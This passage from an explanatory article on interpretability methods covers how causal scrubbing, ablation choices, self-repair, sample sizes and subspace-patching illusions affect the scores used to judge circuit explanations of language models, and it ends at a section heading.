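The first hypothesis recovered 88 per cent although it was wrong about what two of its three heads compute. Those two heads also respond when a string begins with a closing bracket. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93 per cent and halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues note that nobody could have told from the 88 per cent score alone that anything was missing. If the feature named in a hypothesis is strongly correlated with the one the component uses, most of the swaps are harmless, so the score barely drops.

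The more detailed hypotheses in the lower rows score lower because they permit more swaps and each extra claim could be wrong. At the other extreme, the claim that the model's final output encodes whether the string is balanced permits only swaps between strings with the same answer. It recovers 100 per cent of the loss but explains nothing about the mechanism. So the 72 per cent for the most detailed hypothesis may be better evidence of understanding than the 93 per cent for a vaguer one. Scores are only really comparable between hypotheses that make about equally specific claims.

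### Worse than a constant guess

Despite its 72 per cent score, the scrubbed model did worse than someone could do without looking at the strings. In the dataset, 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so giving every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would result in a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, more than twice as high.

Both figures are correct. The shuffled baseline is very easy to beat because the intact model is extremely confident. The loss on each string is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct answer. After shuffling, the model is wrong on 39 per cent of strings and its average loss is 4.30, so each error has a loss of about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of around 1 in 60,000. Compared with 4.30, a loss of 1.22 looks like a great improvement.

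Applying the formula to the published figures with other measures and baselines gives very different scores for the same experiment:

| Measure | What counts as zero | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Shuffled labels (4.30) | 72% |
| Loss | The constant guess (0.573) | −113% |
| Accuracy | Shuffled labels (61%) | 54% |
| Accuracy | Always answering "unbalanced" (74%) | 31% |

The research team later acknowledged the problem and said they should probably have included the constant guess in their results. But they still considered the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, so the penalty is enormous whenever a swap leads it to the wrong answer. They expected a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's outputs, fitted to the dataset, to make it much better than a constant guess.

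The accuracy figures partly support them. The scrubbed model is right 82 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". If it assigned 82 per cent confidence to every answer, its loss would be 0.47, slightly better than the constant guess's 0.573. A critic replied that it is fine to evaluate explanations in ways that make them worse than a constant, but that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without a very thorough justification. That seems right, and the justification is easier to judge when the table includes the constant guess. Even the best bracket hypothesis, which scores 93 per cent, recovers only 48 per cent when the constant guess is the baseline.

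### Good enough, or nearly useless?

The second case was induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts "B". In the standard account, two attention heads in a small two-layer model produce this behaviour. One copies the identity of each token to the next position. The other, the induction head, attends to the position after an earlier "A" and predicts the token there.

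*Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a reader's notes on the research, reports that the first hypothesis about induction recovered 35 per cent of the loss and a revised one recovered 86 per cent. The comparison is more informative than either number alone. Even if it is unclear what 35 per cent means in absolute terms, a large rise on the same scale is evidence that the revision added something the model uses.

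A few months after publication, a member of the causal scrubbing team commented that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its numbers. He mentioned scores like 20 and 50 per cent, which are lower than most of the published ones, and said he didn't know whether they meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. At 95 per cent, he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct. With the scores they had, he thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for making advanced AI safe or so incomplete as to be practically useless for it. He wanted to settle the question by testing what people can do with an explanation.

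He is uncertain about usefulness, but a score can be evidence about a mechanism even when nobody knows how useful the explanation is. For the score to be evidence, we need an estimate of how false hypotheses of similar detail would score, which the scrubbing percentage doesn't provide. Zero per cent on its scale corresponds only to the false hypothesis that outputs are unrelated to inputs, which few people believed.

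Some researchers think causal scrubbing is too strict a test of a circuit. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* defends the strictness. It argues that the hypothesis implies that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average result unchanged, so if the result does change, it is hard to see how the hypothesis could be true as stated. This is correct for the exact hypothesis, but almost no hypothesis about a large model would pass the test. A researcher rarely believes that her hypothesis is exactly right. She believes something like "these heads mostly do this", and for that weaker claim a moderate score can be what she should expect. She does need to say in advance what "mostly" means, because otherwise no score could be evidence against her claim.

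### Averages that hide errors

The same comment points out that a false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so a perfect score isn't proof either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests this with small hand-built programs, where the correct explanation is known.

The first results are encouraging because, on one task, the score measured how wrong a hypothesis was and not just whether it was wrong. The program in this task adds four digits in a fixed order, and the test covered all 24 hypotheses about that order. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the scrubbed loss, which is correct because they go into the same addition. The loss rose with the number of remaining steps a hypothesis got wrong.

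Another program exposed a failure. It adds up a list of digits whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so it is always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry. Scrubbing therefore replaces that entry at random:

- In half of the runs the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the program's mistake and brings the error down to 0.
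- In the last quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error after scrubbing is 2, the same as before. With shuffled labels it is 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. But half of the individual results changed, which comparing them one by one would have revealed.

This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, since otherwise scrubbing cannot improve any of its answers. The bracket classifier's loss is almost zero, so very little cancellation can occur in its scrubbed losses. The IOI score is more vulnerable because a logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts can offset failures on others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* prevents this by clipping each score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging. Two prompts with recoveries of 1.4 and 0.6 average 1.0 without clipping and 0.8 with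 it.

Comparing averages lets researchers leave any noise in a model's behaviour unexplained. The appendix *Causal scrubbing* argues that a test requiring the scrubbed model to match the original on every input would force them to explain that noise as well. But they can keep the average as the headline score and still look at the spread, since an average can't show which inputs to examine. In the bracket study, a plot of individual strings showed that one of the count heads already marked as unbalanced about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test. Under the hypothesis, that head should not have been able to detect that those strings were unbalanced.

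### Exact on some inputs, wrong on others

A hypothesis that is exactly right for only some inputs can also produce a moderate average. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis in which 70 per cent of interchange interventions succeed is mostly right or completely misleading.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to look for intermediate results in each layer. Up to layer 4 they could find the three numbers stored separately, and by layer 11 only the total. In between, each hypothesis was only partly accurate, including the best partial-sum hypothesis, that the model had added the first two numbers. They concluded that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs.

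So Pîslar and colleagues allowed the hypothesis to vary with the input. For each simple hypothesis, they tested swaps between all pairs of inputs and recorded which ones worked. They then searched for the largest group of inputs within which the hypothesis reached a chosen accuracy, assigned those inputs to it, and tried the other hypotheses on the rest. They assigned any leftover inputs to the trivial hypothesis that the layer contains the answer. That hypothesis is always accurate, like the claim about the bracket classifier's final output, so they measured the strength of a combined hypothesis by the share of inputs assigned to its other parts.

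In their second task, the model had to classify logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)" as true or false. There were only 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, single hypotheses were perfectly accurate on at most 50 per cent of them. One combination of hypotheses was perfectly accurate on 75 per cent, and another on 88 per cent. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80 per cent, every hypothesis, single or combined, covered all the inputs. The same hypothesis can therefore be described as 80 per cent accurate on all the inputs or perfectly accurate on half of them.

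A swap involves two inputs, so if a hypothesis holds for a share *s* of the inputs and every swap involving any other input fails, the accuracy is *s*². An accuracy of 70 per cent would then mean that the hypothesis holds for 84 per cent of inputs. But swaps can also succeed by luck, so interchange accuracy has a baseline, even when it isn't subtracted from the score. When the only possible outputs are "true" and "false", a swap with an arbitrary effect gives the predicted output about half the time. A hypothesis that holds for half of the inputs would then score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63 per cent, and one that holds for none would score about 50 per cent.

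The gain from combining hypotheses is weaker evidence than it looks. An additional hypothesis gives the search more ways to cover inputs, so coverage would tend to rise even if some of the matches were accidental. The search also based its groups on which swaps had worked, and on the logic task it used all 64 inputs, leaving none to test the grouping on. A rule stated in advance, such as "the model adds the first two numbers first whenever the first is small", would be much more convincing, because it predicts which new inputs will fail. Similarly, the IOI circuit performs unevenly across objects and places. A list of the prompts on which it fails is useful, but the list would become part of the explanation only if it came with a reason that predicts further failures.

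### How many tests, and of what

Even a well-chosen score is an average over a limited number of tests, so another sample of tests would give a slightly different score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* first requires the researcher to declare two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. The true score is the average over both distributions, and the experiment only estimates it.

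If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, a formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent tests that are enough:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the true score lies outside it. For a margin of plus or minus 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, both are 0.05, and ln(40) / 0.005 comes to 738 tests. A margin of 0.01 at the same confidence level requires 18,445 tests. So 738 tests are too few to distinguish a score of 87 per cent from one of 89 per cent by this method.

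The figure of 738 tests is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. The simplest estimate that stays valid however often she checks the score needs 4,172. Scanning many components also requires more tests per component. To keep the overall risk of error at 5 per cent across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, she would divide δ by 144, which means 1,732 tests per head even with a fixed sample size.

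Hoeffding's formula gives wide margins because it assumes that results vary as much as possible. A method that adapts to the variation it observes can require far fewer tests. In one experiment, the adaptive method took 125 tests to certify that a perfect explanation was at least 95 per cent accurate, while Hoeffding's formula took 4,172. On the IOI task, circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 96 and 97 per cent of the behaviour over 2,000 tests. Hoeffding's margin of 7 points was far too wide to rank them. The adaptive method reduced the margin to half a point, but the intervals for the smallest and largest circuits still overlapped slightly.

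The choice of interventions can matter much more than any of this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test replaced some of these units' activations with those from another image, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

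| How the simplified network was made | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 10% | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units whose activations vary most | 99% | 69% |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98% | 56% |
| Keeping units at random | 95% | 52% |

With mild swaps, even a random half of the units scored 95 per cent, so a score in the nineties is poor evidence that someone has found the units that matter. With severe swaps, no simplified version scored close to 90 per cent. The choice of disagreement measure made no detectable difference at swap probabilities of 20 per cent or less, but at 50 per cent two reasonable measures gave the same simplification scores of 67 and 58 per cent.

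More tests won't bring the 99 and 69 per cent scores together, because each is a fairly precise measurement for a different set of interventions. The recommended practice is to report scores for several sets, from weak to strong. A reader who sees only one score needs to know how much of the model the researcher changed to judge whether it is high.

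## How replacement values and compensation change the score

Readers need to know what a researcher replaced the original activations with, as well as how much of the model she changed. The same circuit can score above 100 per cent or below zero depending on the replacement values and a few other seemingly technical choices. The rest of the model may also compensate for the loss of a component, making an important component appear unimportant.

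### What each replacement removes

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which overwriting a component's activation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later components need, and only this effect measures the component's importance. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or has to combine signals that contradict each other in ways that never occurred in training.

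Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) illustrate the difference in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with a model that had to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with average activations, accuracy fell to about 33 per cent, the level of random guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer.

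| Replacement | What goes in the component's place | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Later components treat zero as "no information" |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | The behaviour under study excludes whatever those prompts share, and later components can handle an average that no single prompt produces |
| Resampling | The component's activation on another prompt | The other prompt's information doesn't mislead the rest of the model |
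| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Any damage that remains comes from missing information |

Li and Janson propose the last of these. To ablate a component A, they use gradient descent to look for the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's output on a random input X from the task, M_A(X, a) is its output when A is set to a, and L is a penalty for the difference between them. The constant a is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best constant. Resampling cannot either, because its damage is averaged over many constants, each at least as harmful as the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage under these methods must be spoofing.

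On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. For a typical component, then, at least two thirds of the effect that researchers usually measure would come from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

The constants used in optimal ablation carry no information about the input, but they can still help with the task, for example by favouring the most common answer. Someone who ablates everything outside a circuit can tune a separate constant for each ablated component, which would improve the scores of false circuits too. A high score under optimal ablation is therefore evidence for a circuit only if false circuits of the same size score lower after the same tuning.

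### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues did an early systematic study of how such choices affect circuit scores. They list seven well-known circuit studies, no two of which used the same method. Zhang and Nanda had already compared a smaller set of choices for activation patching.

They then rescored the IOI circuit using variations on the method that gave the 87 per cent score. That method used mean ablation and counted each head only at certain token positions. The score fell when they used resampling instead of means, and also when they ignored token positions. It rose when they computed the means from a larger set of prompts.

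Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads also raised the score. Each replacement then reached only one later component, as in path patching. This version tests the IOI hypothesis most directly, because the hypothesis specifies connections, yet the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The hypothesis presumably leaves out connections that normally weaken that preference.

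The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 138 per cent. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second calculation, and the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on a few of them.

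Miller and colleagues also show that there may be no single correct circuit. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which don't vary between prompts. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and its three search methods failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and adapted the methods to score individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

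The replacement value is therefore part of the claim. Replacing activations with their means over prompts that all require a name preserves the information that leads GPT-2 to output a name, so the 87 per cent score measures how well the circuit chooses between names. To also explain why the model outputs a name at all, a researcher would need zero ablation and should expect a larger circuit.

### Seven choices at once

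Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether such choices change a researcher's conclusions, not just the score. The motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. This documentation is of little use if another competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would explain the model differently.

Mahale varied seven choices: the circuit search objective, the type of replacement, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt set and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves.

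Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Using the same type of replacement throughout lowered this only to 70.1 per cent, and using the same metric lowered it to 59.4 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

Much of the disagreement is about size, however. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of the total) was that many components in the early layers are responsible, and the next (28.5 per cent) was that a few components in the late layers are. Mahale calls these contradictory, but they could both be true. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the first statement, while a third of all the circuits had only ten connections. A ten-connection circuit may contain just the last steps of a process that a large circuit covers from the beginning.

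Mahale also ran a comparison using only circuits of equal size, with size removed from the statements. Disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent limit Mahale had set in advance. For random circuits of the same sizes, it was 38.2 per cent. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour happens, but two reasonable analysts would still name different parts of the model about a quarter of the time. The type of replacement matters here mainly because it affects circuit size. Together with the choice of corrupted prompts, it accounted for most of the variation in size. The study covers one model and one task, and it leaves out optimal ablation because the software doesn't offer it.

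### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Scores that depend on the replacement value could still rank circuits correctly, which is all an automated search needs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do.

They began with published circuits for four tasks and with ten small models from a benchmark called InterpBench, whose true mechanisms are known. From each of these reference circuits they removed some components and added the same number from elsewhere in the model, so that all the circuits they compared were equally large. They judged every circuit by two criteria:

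- **F**, the faithfulness score, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. They computed it with resampled, mean and zero replacements.
- **Q**, the held-out behaviour, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's. They always computed it with resampled activations outside the circuit.

They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher Q has the lower F. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the four published tasks. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year, so Q is the share of completions that do so. The other two tasks are completing the documentation of a Python function and predicting the letters of an acronym.

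| Task | F with resampling | F with means | F with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation ranked pairs of these Greater-Than circuits no better than a coin toss would. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit with the higher F had a Q that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Scores based on logit differences or probability differences also misranked many pairs.

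Geng and colleagues saw the same problem in circuits that automated methods had found. They ran four such methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. On the four published tasks, with resampling for both F and Q, between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs were misranked, depending on the method.

The practical problem is smaller than those percentages suggest. The median misranked pair differed by 0.67 points in Q, and 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. For most of these tasks, Q is an average over 300 answers (100 prompts, each with activations from three other prompts), so a difference of 0.67 points is two answers. Testing another 100 prompts could easily reverse a difference that small.

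Q is also a problematic standard because running a circuit requires putting something in place of the rest of the model, and Geng and colleagues always use resampled activations. The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent shows that zeros and resampled activations rank the same circuits differently, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. If they had measured Q with zeros, the zero-based F would presumably have agreed with it much more often. Where F also uses resampling, the replacement type is the same, so the disagreement must come from the different prompts or from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers.

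Geng and colleagues defend Q by showing that it falls as they damage a circuit. The published IOI circuit has a Q of 99 per cent, and replacing three quarters of its connections lowers the average Q to 48 per cent. This is a reasonable defence, although the published Docstring circuit has a Q of only 34 per cent, which is lower than the average for circuits found by three of the four discovery methods. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without containing its mechanism.

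InterpBench provides better evidence, because its correct circuits don't depend on Q. In one of its tasks, Geng and colleagues made 30 circuits by replacing three quarters of the true mechanism's connections. All 30 scored higher than the true mechanism when the replacement values were zeros, but none did when they were resampled activations. Zero ablation therefore failed on this task, while the case against resampling is much weaker.

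### Restoring the intact signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion", meaning that the replacements change the inputs to the circuit's components. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered or reference circuits. In each pair, Q differed by at least half a point and the worse circuit scored better on F on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated F.

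In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough. These were typically all the excluded inputs to a single component.

This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per case. Suppose restoring signals only shuffled the scores, and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of reversing both rankings by accident. Fifty independent attempts would then succeed at least once 99.5 per cent of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, and the true chance is unknown. One could estimate it by running the same search on pairs that F had ranked correctly and counting how often the search made the ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. They also warn that the restored signals may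 contain information the circuit would not compute on its own. Their experiment shows that rankings are sensitive to signals outside the circuit, but it is only weak evidence that intact signals make the rankings more accurate.

### Why a true hypothesis can have a weak effect

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while compensation makes it look less important. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads took over from the ablated name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

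McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport someone plays, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

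This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues plot, ablating one attention layer made another one shortly after it contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. The compensation was partial, and it was unexpected because the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

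Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as follows:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 after ablation, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up for 60 per cent of the loss. Across a million tokens of text, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the open language model Pythia-1B, and for late heads in several other model families. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the model's prediction.

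Part of the repair requires no backup component at all. Before the model calculates its logits, an operation called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and everything that remains gets larger. For a head whose output affects only the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

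change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for around 30 per cent of self-repair.

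The size of this effect also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head contributed most, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91 per cent with resampling, 99 per cent with means and 100 per cent with zeros. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's logit even where that head had been helping.

A weak effect should lower confidence in a hypothesis less when other parts of the model can compensate for the ablated component. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a head supplies some information, and ablating the head does almost nothing. If the head is irrelevant, the chance of this result is 95 per cent. If she ignores compensation and puts the chance at only 10 per cent under her hypothesis, her confidence falls to about 3 per cent. If she thinks backups would hide the effect half of the time, it falls to about 12 per cent.

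### Ablating suspected backups together

A researcher who suspects that head B takes over when head A fails can test this by ablating A alone, B alone, and both together, instead of guessing how often backups hide an effect. The table gives invented logit differences for two possibilities.

| Ablated | A is irrelevant | B compensates for A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A | 3.4 | 3.4 |
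| B | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A and B | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Only the joint ablation distinguishes the two cases. The interaction, which is the joint drop minus the two separate drops, is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 if A is irrelevant and 2.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 2.0 if B compensates for A. Once B is gone, removing A causes a further drop of 0.1 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

The interaction can also be negative. If the output needs both A and B, ablating either one may reduce it by 2.0, and ablating both may still reduce it by only 2.0, which gives an interaction of −2.0. The effects of single ablations therefore needn't add up to 100 per cent of a behaviour. Their sum is too small when components are redundant and too large when components depend on each other.

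A large interaction is good evidence of compensation only if the researcher chose B in advance, rather than searching hundreds of combinations for one that breaks the model. Ablating more components also does more general damage, so she should check that ablating B together with a head she doesn't suspect has a smaller effect. She should also check that B's direct effect grows when she ablates A, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers.

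An interaction near zero doesn't prove that A is irrelevant, because there may be a third backup, or LayerNorm may be compensating for the loss. Researchers can instead hold every later component, including the LayerNorm factor, at its value from the original run while ablating A. Nothing can then compensate, so they don't have to guess which heads are backups. But this measures only the direct effect, so it would miss a head that only supplies information to other heads.

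When one layer compensated for another that had been ablated, McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether it only restored the answer's logit or also supplied information that later layers normally get from the ablated layer. They suggest that joint ablation, meaning ablating several layers at once, could show which.

### What to report

A researcher should say before the test which replacement fits her claim, and why. If the claim is that a circuit chooses between two names, she might use mean or resampled activations from prompts with other names. A low score from replacing activations with zeros would be weak evidence against this claim, because zeros also remove whatever leads the model to produce a name at all.

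She should still report the scores for several types of replacement, giving the full range rather than an average. Miller and colleagues also ask for a precise description of the procedure, which would include whether she ablated components or connections, which token positions she ablated, which prompts supplied the replacements, and how she averaged.

If a researcher's circuit scores higher than the alternatives under every sensible replacement value, that is better evidence than one high score. If the ranking depends on the replacement value, readers need to know which one the researcher relied on. Mahale proposes a stricter rule that researchers list all defensible settings, run them, and report the share that lead to the same conclusion. For a single component, the useful numbers are its direct effect, its total effect, and its effect after the suspected backup components are removed.

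## When an intervention succeeds through a mechanism the model does not use

Backup heads can hide the effect of a component that matters, but the opposite error is also possible. An intervention can change the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts even though the model never uses the proposed mechanism. This happens when the intervention puts the network into a state it doesn't reach on ordinary inputs, and another part of the network then produces the predicted answer.

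### An inert direction joined to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way this can happen when researchers patch a single direction within an activation, as DAS often does, and not the whole activation. If **v** is a direction of length 1, the patch is:

patched activation = original + (source's projection on **v** − original's projection on **v**) × **v**

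The patch changes the output only if the two prompts differ along **v** and movement along **v** affects the output. A direction that the model uses has both properties. But **v** can also have both if it is the sum of two unrelated directions that have one each: a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but which no later component uses, and a dormant direction, which would affect the output if it changed but stays constant on ordinary inputs.

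Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Only h₃ carries the number, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5:

| What she patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
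| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch splits the difference of 4 in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂. This sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces, and h₂'s weight of 2 then adds 4 to the output. The patch works for every pair of inputs, so the false hypothesis that this diagonal carries *x* has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

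### The same pattern in GPT-2

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are therefore disconnected directions, which have no effect on anything later in the model.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads pass information to the name movers about whether the repeated name came first or second, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP layer between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that MLP layer that seemed to carry the name's position, and a similar direction in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher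 logit.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers' attention doesn't read it. Removing a part of the MLP direction that has no effect alone eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

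Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the result doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components, since the layer's activations will usually correlate with the message in the residual stream, and its output can overwrite that message.

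If they are right, removing 46.7 per cent of the logit difference is very weak evidence that the MLP carries the name's position. This partial success would be almost as probable if the MLP played no role, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Researchers can make a model claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by slightly changing one MLP layer's weights, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction, which can work by activating a dormant pathway. This may explain why edits succeed in those layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stores a fact.

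### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They agree that this geometry will be common but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information, not as an illusion.

They first argue that the check for disconnected parts can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, they apply it to h₃, the unit that carries the number. The part of h₃'s direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, 20 per cent of the full effect.

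This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. This is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote, that rescaling would make h₃ look even worse. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because the network has a single output and any patch along the one direction it reads will copy that output. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the check works. An MLP layer in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the check isn't trivial there.

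Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction switched GPT-2's answer to the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. In an earlier study of another model, they had seen accuracies of around 85 per cent. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a single component that consistently removes half of the logit difference is significant.

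Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it may not work for any other facts. The criticism is fair, so the experiment is weak evidence about how DAS performs when used as its developers recommend.

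The two groups mostly agree on the data but disagree about which score matters. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. The problem is worse for researchers who accept partial shifts in the logits as evidence, because the MLP direction could have misled them, while a researcher who insisted on high interchange accuracy would have rejected it at once.

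### Ordinary patches leave the natural distribution

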